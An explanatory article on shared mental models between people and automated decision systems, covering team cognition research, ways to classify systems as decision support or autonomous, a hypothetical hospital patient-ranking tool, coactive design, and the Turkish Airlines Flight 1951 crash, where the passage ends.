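# Shared mental models between people and autonomous decision systems

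## What a shared mental model is

A mental model is a person's lasting, simplified picture of how something works, used to explain it and predict what it will do. A shared mental model is the part of team members' mental models that leads them to the same expectations about the task and each other. Psychologists developed the idea of the mental model, and researchers studying military and aviation crews extended it to teams to explain why some crews coordinate well while barely speaking. The same ideas now apply to people who work with automated decision systems. An operator is anyone who uses, supervises or answers for such a system's decisions while it runs. Operators seldom know fully how the system works, so they act on a picture of what it takes in, how it decides and where it fails.

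### A picture that makes predictions

*Team mental models and team performance* (Lim and Klein, 2006) uses Rouse and Morris's (1986) definition of a mental model as the mechanism by which people describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what state it is in, and predict its future states. The predictions are the part that shows in behaviour, for example in how people use a home thermostat.

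Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed Michigan residents about their heating and found two theories of how a thermostat works. People with what Kempton called the feedback theory believe the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to maintain the temperature they have set. People with the valve theory believe the dial works like a tap or a gas pedal, so that a higher setting makes the furnace put out more heat per minute. In a cold house, someone with the valve theory would turn the dial far past the temperature they want, to warm the place faster, and later turn it down. Someone with the feedback theory would set the temperature they want and wait, because a furnace that runs at one speed heats the house no faster with the dial at maximum. Kempton estimated that between a quarter and half of Americans held the valve theory,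 which is inconsistent with engineering knowledge.

The evidence linking belief to behaviour is weaker than the example suggests. Kempton had automatic records from 26 New Jersey townhouses. In one of them, somebody changed the setting almost every hour that anyone was awake, as a person would who thought the heat needed constant balancing by hand. But Kempton had not interviewed that household, and conceded that a family quarrel over the temperature could produce the same pattern. Aragon, James and Gauthier (2022), in *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, tracked radiator settings in 47 care-home flats for a year. They found that 49% of households adjusted their radiators as people with a feedback model would, 26.5% followed strategies of their own that suggested they did not understand the controls, and the rest barely touched the controls. Some of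 the residents who made few changes may have understood the device well, since a control that holds a temperature by itself needs little attention.

A wrong model can also be useful for years. Kempton thought the valve theory might be highly functional in normal daily use. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022) repeats the psychologist Donald Norman's observation that people press a calculator's "clear" key many more times than necessary. The habit works, so nothing corrects the belief behind it. A wrong model of an AI system can do more harm. The workshop proposal *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) gives the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software, cannot read the files listed in .gitignore. That list only tells version-control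 software which files to leave out of its records, so the programmer may unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company.

### From Craik to teams

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the idea of a mental model its classic form in *The Nature of Explanation* (Craik, 1943). He asked how a person can know that a bridge will bear a train without building it and sending a train across. His answer was that the person translates the outside process into symbols, works on the symbols until they yield others, and translates the result back into an expectation about the world. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, already did something similar. It looked nothing like the sea, but it combined oscillations in the way that tides do and so gave the water level at any hour. Craik proposed that the brain also carries a "small-scale model" of reality and of its owner's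 possible actions, which it can use to try out alternatives in advance. He noted that every such model must break down somewhere because it differs from the thing it imitates.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce anticipated Craik. According to the website *What are mental models?*, he wrote in 1896 of reasoning as experiments on a mental diagram. The later psychology of mental models developed independently of Craik. *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) describes how it began more than 25 years after Craik's book, as an account of how people understand what they hear and read. In this theory, which Philip Johnson-Laird set out at length in 1983, a listener builds a model whose structure matches the situation described. Someone who learns that the cup is left of the plate and the plate is left of the spoon can see from the model that the cup is left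 of the spoon, without using a rule of logic. Craik, by contrast, had thought that reasoning itself used verbal rules.

Johnson-Laird's mental models are short-lived because a reasoner holds them in working memory, the small store for what a person is thinking about at the moment. Researchers on machines and teams usually use the term for a more durable structure in long-term memory that changes slowly with experience. Andrews and colleagues trace their subject to Johnson-Laird but use this long-term definition, which is the useful one for operators because their training has to last from one shift to the next. Sanchez and colleagues complain that researchers on human-AI interaction still use "mental model" interchangeably with related terms such as "folk theory", Kempton's name for beliefs about thermostats.

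Around 1990, researchers began to extend the idea of a mental model from individuals to teams. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993) wanted to know how to train teams. In *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, they hypothesized that team members who understand the task and each other in similar ways can predict what the others will need and do, and can act on the prediction without waiting for a request. The benefit should be greatest when there is no time to talk.

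### Four models for each member

Cannon-Bowers and colleagues proposed that each team member holds as many as four models, because a team has several things to predict. The examples in the table come from an imagined airliner crew that flies with an autopilot.

| Model | What it covers | Example from the cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Procedures, likely events and how to handle them | If the landing-gear light stays dark on approach, the crew breaks off the landing and works through a checklist |
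| Equipment | The machines and how they work | The autopilot holds the altitude only while it is engaged, and a push on the control column can disengage it |
| Team | Teammates' knowledge, skills, habits and weaknesses | The first officer is new to this aircraft and slow to voice a doubt |
| Team interaction | Roles, and who tells whom what, and when | While one pilot deals with a fault, the other flies and watches the altitude |

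Later researchers often group the four into two kinds: taskwork, which covers the task and the equipment, and teamwork, which covers the members and how they interact. Both kinds seem to matter. In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000) had 56 pairs of students fly missions in a combat simulator. Pairs with more similar models of either kind worked together better, and this better teamwork accounted for their better results. Lim and Klein studied 71 newly formed combat teams in the Singapore army. Ten weeks after the teams had formed, the soldiers rated how closely statements about their equipment, procedures and teammates were related. Three weeks later, assessors scored each team on six military tasks. Similarity in taskwork models and similarity in teamwork models both predicted the scores. The army had assigned the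 soldiers at random and trained all the teams alike, which rules out some other explanations, though working well together may also lead teammates to think alike. However, a laboratory study that Mathieu's group published in 2005 found the benefit only for taskwork models.

All these teams consisted of people. The 1993 scheme classes machines as equipment, which is enough for an autopilot that holds a set altitude, but a system that makes its own decisions also belongs in the other rows of the table. Its operators need to know what it does well and badly, much as they would with a colleague. They also need to know which decisions it makes, which it leaves to them, and when it will hand one back. They need this mental model whether or not the machine can have one of its own.

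Some researchers distrust any description of people and autonomous systems as a team. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that people who hear a system called a teammate will expect too much of it, and he prefers words such as "supertool" that present the human as in charge. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* (2022), a National Academies report by a committee of US experts on military AI, grants that present systems fall well short of a good teammate but keeps the metaphor because it draws attention to how people and systems depend on each other. The report adds that calling them a team does not make them equal in ability, responsibility or authority. With that proviso, the word does little harm. Shneiderman's warning is also about mental models, since a label can give people a wrong model of the system.

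### Knowing how it works and knowing what it is doing

In December 1972 the crew of Eastern Airlines Flight 401 became absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged. The aircraft descended into the Florida Everglades. In *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas treat the crash as a failure of situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The crew did not know what their autopilot was doing, however well they understood autopilots in general.

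Mica Endsley, the engineer whose definition most of this research uses, divides situation awareness into three levels, each depending on the one before. At level 1, perception, a pilot sees that the altimeter reading is falling. At level 2, comprehension, the pilot realises that the autopilot is no longer holding the altitude. At level 3, projection, the pilot foresees that the aircraft will hit the ground unless someone acts. The crew of Flight 401 failed at level 1, so they never reached levels 2 and 3.

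A mental model resembles situation awareness in that both help a person explain and predict. But the model stays in long-term memory whatever is going on, so a person can "run" it at a desk to work out what the autopilot would do if a pilot leaned on the column, whereas situation awareness exists only in a particular situation, when the person applies the model to what they see and hear. The model helps the person attend to the instruments that matter and fill gaps with reasonable defaults. A good model is therefore necessary for good awareness but does not guarantee it, since even an expert can look away at the wrong moment.

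In a traditional cockpit, the division of labour is stable enough for a crew to learn it once. The National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022) describes arrangements in which tasks pass back and forth between person and system as needs change. Operators then have to track the division of labour minute by minute, as well as events outside.

### Compatible expectations

Stout and colleagues say in a footnote that team members share a mental model when their knowledge is compatible, whether or not it overlaps, so that each can interpret and predict what the others do. Members don't all need to know everything, which would be impossible for any complicated system and would defeat the purpose of having specialists. In their example, a fighter aircraft has a pilot and an officer who runs the radar. The pilot doesn't need to understand in detail how the radar works, but does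 need to know when the radar scope fails to show some crucial piece of flight information, so that the pilot can pass it to the officer without being asked.

Older studies of aircrews suggest the same. In 1952 Hemphill and Rush tested members of B-29 bomber crews on the duties of the colleagues they dealt with, and the crews of those who scored higher also received better ratings for their work. In a simulator experiment that Volpe and colleagues published in 1996, two-person teams that knew more about each other's roles performed better. They volunteered information more, though they did not talk more often overall. However, Stout and colleagues acknowledge that without experiments it is hard to specify which parts of the knowledge a team must share.

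Endsley's definition of team situation awareness is a workable standard. It requires each member to have the awareness that their own responsibilities demand. Information does not count if the person who needs it lacks it. Two people may also need different things from the same fact. Bad weather means altered flight patterns to an air planner and delayed supply vehicles to an army planner. On a team that runs an automated decision system, an engineer may know what data the system learned from, an operator may know which of today's inputs look odd, and a supervisor may know what would justify switching the system off. None of them needs to know all of this, but the operator must know that the engineer can tell whether an odd input is new to the system, and all three must expect the same response when the operator raises an alarm. Their expectations must also be correct, since team members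 can agree and still be wrong.

### From prediction to reliance

People's expectations of a system affect how much they rely on it. Trust is the expectation that the system will do its part when the person is exposed to the consequences. Reliance is whether the person then accepts the system's output, checks it or overrides it. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand.

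The National Academies committee judged that a person and an AI system together will do better than either alone only if people can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions based on its output, and control it in time. Prediction matters because an operator who cannot tell when the system will err has no sound basis for choosing which outputs to check. Whoever sets up or approves such a team therefore needs to work out how to help its human members predict the system correctly.

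## Working out whether the system supports decisions or adapts and decides itself

An operator's experience with a system is a good guide to its behavior only while the system stays the same. A nurse who has used a risk score for two years has seen how it goes wrong and expects it to keep going wrong in the same ways. If the software behind the score began using different measurements last week, her experience is a less reliable guide, and she may not know it. Before anyone decides what operators should learn, someone has to find out how far the system can change and how much it does without the operators.

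A decision-support tool applies a fixed method to a fixed list of inputs to produce advice, and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous decision system decides or acts itself and may change its inputs or methods without a person ordering each change. Many systems fall between these two. An autopilot that holds an altitude acts by itself, but always in the same way. A shopping site's recommendations change all the time, but the customer still decides what to buy.

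### Five questions to ask

Whoever has to classify a system can put five questions to its supplier and to the people who will maintain it:

1. Which inputs does the system use, and who or what can change them?
2. By which method does it turn them into an output, and who or what can change the method?
3. Does it go on learning after deployment?
4. Does it advise or act?
5. Does the operator hear of each change?

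The list of inputs should be the one the running system uses, which may differ from the one in the sales brochure. It should also cover changes that people may not think of as changes to the system, such as a laboratory's new analyser that gives slightly higher results. The method includes any thresholds and any choice between models. A supplier's quarterly update changes the method, but a person orders each update and can announce it. Software that picks one of three models for each case changes its method by itself, perhaps many times an hour.

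People assessing a system need to ask separately whether it learns, because learning is harder to test than switching between models. A hospital can test software that switches between three unchanging models by testing all three before it buys. But if the software keeps adjusting a model to new cases, the hospital will eventually be using a model that nobody has tested, though regulators can approve some planned changes to medical AI in advance.

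A useful test of whether a system advises or acts is what happens when the operator does nothing. If no action follows, the system advises, but if the action goes ahead unless she stops it, the system acts, whatever its supplier calls it. Notice counts only if it reaches the person who relies on the output before she relies on it, so an email to the IT department doesn't count.

A system is a decision-support tool if only people can change its inputs and method, it does not learn while in use, and nothing happens until a person decides. It is an autonomous decision system if it decides or acts by itself and can also change its inputs or method. For anything in between, it is more useful to describe separately whether the system acts by itself and whether it can change than to choose a label, because these abilities cause different problems. An operator has less time to step in when a system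 acts by itself, and she may be unable to predict a system that changes, even if it only gives advice. People who work with an adaptive advisory system therefore need much the same preparation as people who work with an autonomous one.

### Four stages of automation

Making a decision involves several jobs, and a machine may do some of them and not others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four stages, which correspond to stages in the way people process information:

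- **Gathering information:** sensing and recording the inputs.
- **Analysing it:** drawing inferences from the inputs, such as a trend or a prediction.
- **Choosing:** selecting one course of action from the alternatives.
- **Acting:** carrying out the choice.

Each stage can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. A car's satellite navigation gathers and analyses information automatically and proposes a route, but the driver does all the steering. Cruise control is nearly the opposite, since the driver chooses the speed and the car maintains it. An older scale that Sheridan had published with William Verplank had a single range from one to ten, so it could not be used to show this difference.

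The stages also show where to look for changes in the system. An operator normally sees only the final recommendation or action. She may notice odd recommendations if the system begins to choose differently, but its output may look the same as before if it begins to gather different information. It is therefore useful to ask about inputs and methods at each stage, especially the first.

The engineer David Kaber questioned how useful the model is to designers. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others would meet some of Kaber's concerns. Their dispute matters less to someone who only has to describe a finished system. A designer cannot decide from the stages alone how much automation to build into each, but an approver can use them to identify which jobs the machine already does.

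### A hospital system that ranks patients

A hospital ward of thirty patients, for example, might use software that ranks them for urgent review by a doctor. The operator is the nurse in charge. The hospital can use either a support form or an adaptive form of the software.

| Question | Support form | Adaptive form |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness. Only the hospital can change the list | The same six, but the software drops any sensor that it judges faulty and pulls in facts from the clinical notes |
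| Method | Each measurement scores from zero to three points, and the software adds them up | The software switches between several statistical models, according to which has predicted best in recent weeks |
| Learning | None | The software learns which model to prefer. The models themselves stay fixed |
| Advice or action | The nurse reads the list and decides whom the doctor sees first | The software pages the doctor when a new patient reaches the top of the list. The nurse can cancel the call |
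| Notice of changes | The hospital tells the nurses before any change | None |

The support form gathers and analyses information automatically. It partly automates the choice by ranking the patients, but it takes no action. The adaptive form automates all four stages. Parasuraman and colleagues emphasise that automation generally changes people's work as well as reducing it. Under either form, the nurse has less to do, and she now checks a list instead of looking for the sickest patient.

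The nurse can predict much of what the support form will do, because the same measurements always give the same score. A patient with six points ranks above a patient with four, but if the second patient's blood pressure falls far enough to add three points, he will overtake the first. She can also predict the mistakes. When the clip that measures oxygen slips off a finger, the reading drops and a healthy patient moves up the list, so she checks the clip before she calls anyone. Beta-blockers, a common group of heart drugs, slow the pulse, so a patient who takes them can deteriorate without the racing pulse that would earn him points. The score doesn't include drugs, so the nurse has learned to move these patients up by hand.

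The adaptive form may well rank patients better on average. Dropping faulty sensors and using the notes are both sensible improvements, but each makes part of what she knew about the system out of date.

A slipped oxygen clip no longer sends a healthy patient to the top of the ranking, because the software can discard readings from a sensor it classifies as faulty. But poor circulation also makes the signal from a finger weak and erratic, and some patients with poor circulation are very ill. The software may classify their sensors as faulty too and discard the one reading that would have raised the alarm. When the system only supported decisions, a low rank meant, among other things, that the recorded oxygen level was acceptable, but now it may mean that the software left the oxygen level out.

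The beta-blockers cause a different difficulty. If the notes mention the drug, the current model may already allow for it, and if it does, a nurse who still moves the patient up by hand repeats the correction. If the notes omit the drug, her correction is still needed. She cannot tell from the list whether the model has already made it.

She also can no longer assume that a change in rank reflects a change in the patients. Suppose a man moves from ninth to second overnight. With the support form, either he has got worse or some of the people above him have improved or gone home. With the adaptive form, his condition may be unchanged, and the software may have switched models. A good record last month is also weaker evidence of how the system will perform this month, because a different model may have produced it.

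She can still predict the limits that the designers fixed. The software will only rank patients and page the doctor, never order a treatment, and it will use only models that the hospital has approved. She might also expect a patient with several grossly abnormal readings to rank high under any reasonable model, but that is a guess until somebody tests it, and it doesn't hold if the software has stopped using the relevant sensors.

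The adaptive form is hard to predict, but not because it pages the doctor. If the fixed score paged the doctor at seven points, the nurse would know exactly when it would happen. Her problem would be that the doctor was already on the way before she had looked at the clip. Telling her what the adaptive software has changed would restore much of what she has lost. If the list showed that the software had ignored a patient's oxygen reading since two in the morning, she could measure it herself.

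### How official schemes draw the line

Regulators and armed forces have made classifications for their own purposes. None of the three below covers all five questions, and the same system can be classified differently under each.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI in aviation mainly by whether the person or the system has authority, meaning the ability to make decisions without the other's approval. Its concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02 (2024), defines six levels, building on the four stages.

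| Level | What the system does | Authority of the human user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, assistance | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B, assistance | Helps the user choose, for example by suggesting a radio frequency | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically under the user's direction, as in an automatic landing that the pilot can break off | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Takes some decisions and actions in relative independence, as a virtual co-pilot might | Partial |
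| 3A, advanced automation | Decides and acts while a person steps in only on an alert, as with a fleet of drones | Limited |
| 3B, advanced automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | Not applicable |

The most important distinction for mental models is between cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the system helps the user reach the user's own goal, and the tasks are divided according to a pattern set in advance. EASA illustrates such a pattern with a system that manages an aircraft's altitude, which may handle only the speed during the cruise but also control the flaps, ailerons and thrust during the initial climb. In collaboration, the user and the system share a goal and can redivide the tasks in real time, so they have to communicate and keep a common view of the situation. Collaboration, unlike cooperation, therefore requires a pilot to keep track of who is doing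 what.

Issue 02 covers only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval, so it leaves out systems that learn in service. It gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2 but not for Level 3. In June 2026 EASA published a proposed Issue 03, open for comment until 12 August, that adds Level 3 and more techniques, such as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). The agency's current outline also has a Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with a user or affecting a decision, as EASA explained in a paper for an aviation conference in September 2026. According to the online summary *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the proposed issue describes "delegated oversight" for some Level 3 systems, in which a separate, independent system does the monitoring that a person would otherwise do. Under this arrangement, nobody may be able to notice during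 operation that a mental model is out of date.

By EASA's standards, the support form of the ward software would be at Level 1B. The adaptive form would be at Level 2, but only because it pages the doctor unless the nurse intervenes. Dropping sensors and switching models make the software hard to predict but would not raise its level.

The US Air Force's terms deal more directly with how a system can change. *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019), a book from the office of the Air Force's chief scientist, describes autonomous systems by their task, peer and cognitive flexibility. Roughly, a system has task flexibility if it can take on different tasks, peer flexibility if it can change its working relationship with people and other machines, and cognitive flexibility if it can change how it approaches a task.

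A review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly gives an example of changing relationships. A drone flies itself to a target, where its pilot takes over the weapons while the drone keeps flying itself. In a larger version, an analyst tells a fleet of drones which radio signals to look for. The drones search by themselves and pass any matches to a second person, who approves a target and hands it to a pilot. A drone in such a fleet may answer to different people within one mission, and each of them needs to know whose instructions it is following.

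The adaptive version of the ward software has no task flexibility, since it only ranks patients and pages a doctor, and it has little peer flexibility. It does have cognitive flexibility, which is enough to make the nurse's predictions unreliable. The Air Force's terms are therefore useful for describing the problem, but they do not provide a test that a system can pass or fail. The book sets out a vision for developers and, according to its disclaimer, does not necessarily represent the Air Force's views.

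US medical law does provide a test, and it turns on whether a clinician can check the advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, explains the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance that it reissued on 29 January 2026. The software has to meet four criteria:

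- It does not process medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
- It works with medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's judgement with recommendations and does not replace or direct it.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

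FDA recommends that suppliers meet the criterion of independent review by identifying the inputs and explaining in plain language how they developed and validated the method. The software should also point out missing, corrupted or unexpected data. AI methods can qualify, but software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency previously attached this limit to the criterion about recommendations, and that it still has not settled when a decision counts as time-critical. FDA's examples offer some guidance. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from a few standard facts, such as smoking and blood pressure,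 but it still oversees the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

By this test even the support form of the ward software would be a medical device. FDA gives a very similar example of a device, software that predicts deaths in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care. The agency also treats a continuous series of sensor readings as a "pattern", which rules out the exemption, whereas vital signs that a nurse takes at separate visits generally do not count as one. A tool can therefore fail the test because the nurse has no time to check it, even if its inputs and method are fixed and she makes every decision. The adaptive form has a further problem, because if it changes its inputs without notice, its label no longer describes the system in use, and even a clinician who studies the label carefully will be reviewing the wrong basis.

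### When a system crosses the line

A sceptic could object that this sorting is pointless because the line between supporting and deciding shifts in use, and tools sold as support often make the decision in practice. FDA itself relies on the evidence for automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. People follow wrong advice, or fail to act because nothing prompted them to, and they do so more when they are in a hurry. Suppose the nurse has ten minutes before the doctor arrives. That gives her twenty seconds for each of thirty patients, which is not enough to read a chart, let alone walk to a bed and look at a clip. She will probably send the doctor to whoever is at the top of the list, in which case the support form has made the decision, though it was meant only to advise.

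AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and can operate other software, switch more openly from supporting decisions to making them. A coding agent may propose edits in the morning and wait for a programmer to approve each one. After the programmer changes a permission setting, the same agent edits files and runs programs by itself in the afternoon.

EASA requires an applicant to assign a system a single level that stays fixed during operation. This is the highest level the system reaches at full capability, and the applicant must assume the higher level when in doubt. EASA contrasts this with scales of automation, on which a system may move up and down during a flight. Under EASA's rule, the coding agent would count as a system that acts, even on a morning when it only makes suggestions. EASA also warns applicants not to split a system into small functions, because a trivial automatic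 step that no user is meant to supervise could then raise the level of the whole system.

Classifying a system by its highest capability makes sense for approval, because an approver has to allow for everything the system may do. It helps the operator less, because a programmer who knows that the agent can act alone still needs to know whether it is doing so now. The questions about inputs, methods and action therefore need two sets of answers, one for what the system can do and one for how it is currently set.

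The remedy for tools that settle decisions by default is to look at how people use them. EASA's conference paper applies this approach to AI tools in aviation organisations. EASA says a tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that it is fit for its purpose, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified as thoroughly as the risk requires. EASA adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. FDA's refusal to exempt time-critical software follows the same reasoning.

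The hospital could find out with fairly little effort whether the tool supports the nurse's decisions or makes them. It could time a proper check of one patient, compare that with the time the nurse has, and count how often she departs from the list. A low count proves little by itself, since the list may usually be right. But if she follows it even when a clip has obviously slipped, she is not making the decision, and the hospital should treat the tool as one that acts. It could then give her more time or add a safeguard that does not depend on her, such as checking a sample of the system's decisions afterwards.

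The sceptic is right that a label such as "decision support" is a poor guide to who decides, and that who decides can change with the staffing on a night shift. The objection is much weaker for the questions about inputs and methods. A rushed nurse may follow a fixed score without thinking, but the score still works as it did last year. If she has a minute to check it, she knows to start with the oxygen clip, whereas with the adaptive form she would not know where to look even if she had the time.

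## Deciding what the operator must know about the system

The nurse checks the oxygen clip first because she knows how a slipped clip distorts the score. She doesn't need to know how the sensor turns light into a percentage. Before training starts, whoever sets up a team has to decide what each operator needs to know about the system.

### Working back from the decisions

It is better to work out what an operator must know from the choices she faces than from the supplier's documentation, which usually describes the system part by part. When the system produces an output, she can accept it, check it, override it or stop using the system, and each choice depends on different knowledge. For the support form of the ward software, the list of what she must know might begin like this.

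| Decision | What the nurse has to judge | What she must know |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the ranking | Whether the list ranks patients by what matters to her | Where each reading comes from, and what the software is designed to rank |
| Check a patient | Which reading is most likely to be wrong | What the software does when a reading fails, and in which patients its mistakes cluster |
| Override the ranking | Whether she knows something relevant that the score leaves out | Which facts the software uses, and which it ignores |
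| Stop using the list | Whether the fault affects one patient or the whole ward | How to switch the software off, what else stops with it, and how to rank patients by hand |

The operator should be told which physical device each input comes from, not just what quantity it measures. A nurse who knows that the oxygen level comes from the clip on the patient's finger knows what to inspect. She may also realize that the oxygen and pulse readings can fail together, because the same clip often measures both.

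Inputs fail in different ways, and the operator needs to know how the software responds to each. If a reading is missing or the sensor reports its own fault, the software might raise an alarm, reuse the last value or carry on without a value. The sensor may also send a wrong number that looks normal, and software that cannot recognise the error will use that number without raising an alarm.

Errors also cluster in some conditions even when every sensor works, for example among patients on beta-blockers. An operator who knows these conditions has at least a rough idea of the system's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong.

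Operators can easily overlook what the system optimises, because its output can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose the adaptive form of the ward software selects whichever model has best predicted transfers to intensive care. Doctors seldom transfer very frail patients there, so a frail man who is getting worse could rank low. The ranking would be correct about his chance of transfer, but it would mislead a nurse who wants to know which patients need a doctor.

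To take over from the system, the operator has to know how to turn it off, whether it will keep acting against her, which other functions she loses when she turns it off, and how much time she has. A review of research on uncrewed ships, *What factors may influence decision-making* (2022), notes that people who are unaware of a system's limits will not know when to take back control, and may have only a short time to do so.

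Finding out which decisions operators really make requires asking them. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) describes an interview procedure developed largely at the US research organisation MITRE. Interviewers spend about ninety minutes with each experienced operator and see at least three to five people in each role. They ask about particular incidents because experts tend to describe their work vaguely. They then sort their notes by theme and write requirements for the system. Operators can report only what they have noticed, so the engineers have to supply the rest, including a complete list of which input drives which function.

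### Observability, predictability and directability

Training can teach the nurse what the software does with a faulty sensor, but she can tell whether it is ignoring one now only if the designers have given her a way to check. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers a method for working out what a design must provide. The method derives three requirements from the ways people and machines depend on each other during a task, including help that is useful but not essential.

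Observability means that each party shows the others the relevant parts of its status and of what it knows about the task, the team and the surroundings. Predictability means that each party's actions are regular enough for the others to rely on when planning their own. Directability means that each party can influence what the others do and take direction from them, through commands, suggestions or warnings.

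The designer builds a requirements table in stages:

1. Divide the task into small steps and list what each step requires, such as sensing an object, interpreting it or moving an arm.
2. For each step, name a possible performer and possible helpers, then repeat the exercise with the roles exchanged.
3. Rate the performer as able to do the step reliably, able but not fully reliable, able to do only part of it, or unable to do it.
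4. Rate each helper as unable to help, necessary, useful for reliability or useful for speed.
5. Choose which kinds of help to support, and write down who must see what, who must be able to predict what, and who must be able to change what.

The rows below come from examples in Johnson and colleagues' work. The first is about an earlier robot that asked a person about obstacles in its path. The others are about their own entry in a contest for simulated disaster-response robots, where the robot had to pick up a hose while a distant operator directed it.

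| Step and abilities | Observability | Predictability | Directability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an obstacle is passable. The robot is not fully reliable, and a person can improve its reliability | The person sees an image of the obstacle | The robot asks whenever it is uncertain, before it goes on | The person's yes or no determines what the robot does |
| Confirm that the hand has grasped the hose. The robot cannot do this, so the person must | A movable 3D view shows the hand and hose from any side, since the hand hides the hose from the camera | The screen shows the robot's next action before it happens | The person can pause, change, repeat or skip the action |
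| Position the arm. Neither the robot nor the person is fully reliable | A virtual arm shows the planned position | The virtual arm is green if the robot can reach the position and red if it cannot | The person drags the virtual arm, or moves single joints |

Each cell is both a requirement for the designer and something for the operator to learn. For instance, she has to know that the robot will ask when it is uncertain, or she cannot interpret its silence. If a cell is empty, she may be unable to make the decision that depends on it, however good her training.

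Automating the hose grasp at first removed one of these provisions. The team recorded a successful grasp as a script and played it back automatically, so the operator could not confirm that the hand was holding the hose. After many failures, they let her watch the script step by step. She still had to abandon the attempt if a step went wrong, so they also let her edit the steps. In the contest's five hose tasks, the team ran about 50 scripts. Half needed no intervention, and eight failed, but the operator recovered from all eight.

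The team beat 25 others, but a contest cannot show how much the method contributed. Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have reached the same solutions without it. They also warn against providing as much information as possible. The aim is to provide enough observability, predictability and directability to support the kinds of help the designer has chosen.

### Turkish Airlines Flight 1951

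On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board published the official account, *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010). For the same investigation, Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009) examined what the pilots could have known about their automation.

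The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing the reflection of a radio signal from the ground. It had two autopilots but only one autothrottle, the device that controls engine power. The first officer, who was new to the airline and still in training, was flying from the right-hand seat with the right autopilot, which took its height from the right altimeter. The autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter, whichever autopilot was on. According to the Dutch Safety Board, the autothrottle would switch to the right altimeter only if the left one registered a fault, but Dekker describes no such backup.

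During the descent, the faulty left altimeter gave a height of minus 8 feet while the aircraft was still thousands of feet up, and a horn sounded several times to warn that the landing gear was not down. The captain remarked "radio altimeter". But the altimeter system classified the reading as valid, so no failure warning appeared and the autothrottle kept using it.

Air traffic control then directed the aircraft onto its final approach close to the runway, above the normal descent path, so the crew had to lose height and speed at the same time. At 2,000 feet they stopped holding altitude and selected a steeper descent, not knowing that this met the last condition for an autothrottle mode called "retard flare". This mode cuts the engines to idle just before touchdown, when the flaps are out and the radio altimeter shows less than 27 feet. The flaps were already out, and the left radio altimeter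 showed minus 8 feet.

The crew expected idle power at that point because they wanted to slow down. Their displays showed the word "RETARD", which also appears during an ordinary descent. The aircraft slowed as they intended for the next 70 seconds according to Dekker, or 75 according to the Dutch Safety Board. Its speed should then have settled at 144 knots, but it kept falling. The right autopilot had the correct height but no control over engine power, so it held the aircraft on the descent path by raising the nose. Meanwhile, the pilots were completing a landing checklist that they had started late.

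At 460 feet the control column began to shake, warning that the wings were about to lose lift. The first officer pushed the throttle levers forward, but the captain took over the controls, probably interrupting him, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the levers back. The levers were not fully forward until nine seconds after the warning began. By then the aircraft had stalled, and at about 350 feet it was too low to recover.

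The pilots knew they had an altimeter problem. The third pilot, who was there to observe, mentioned it during the approach, and the captain agreed. But they had good reason to think it didn't affect them. Boeing's documents for pilots indicated that with the right-hand autopilot on, the right-hand computer controlled the flight path and used the right-hand altimeter. Dekker suggests that the crew may have chosen this setup to isolate the fault, but that is speculative, since Turkish Airlines normally used the right-hand autopilot when the first officer was flying.

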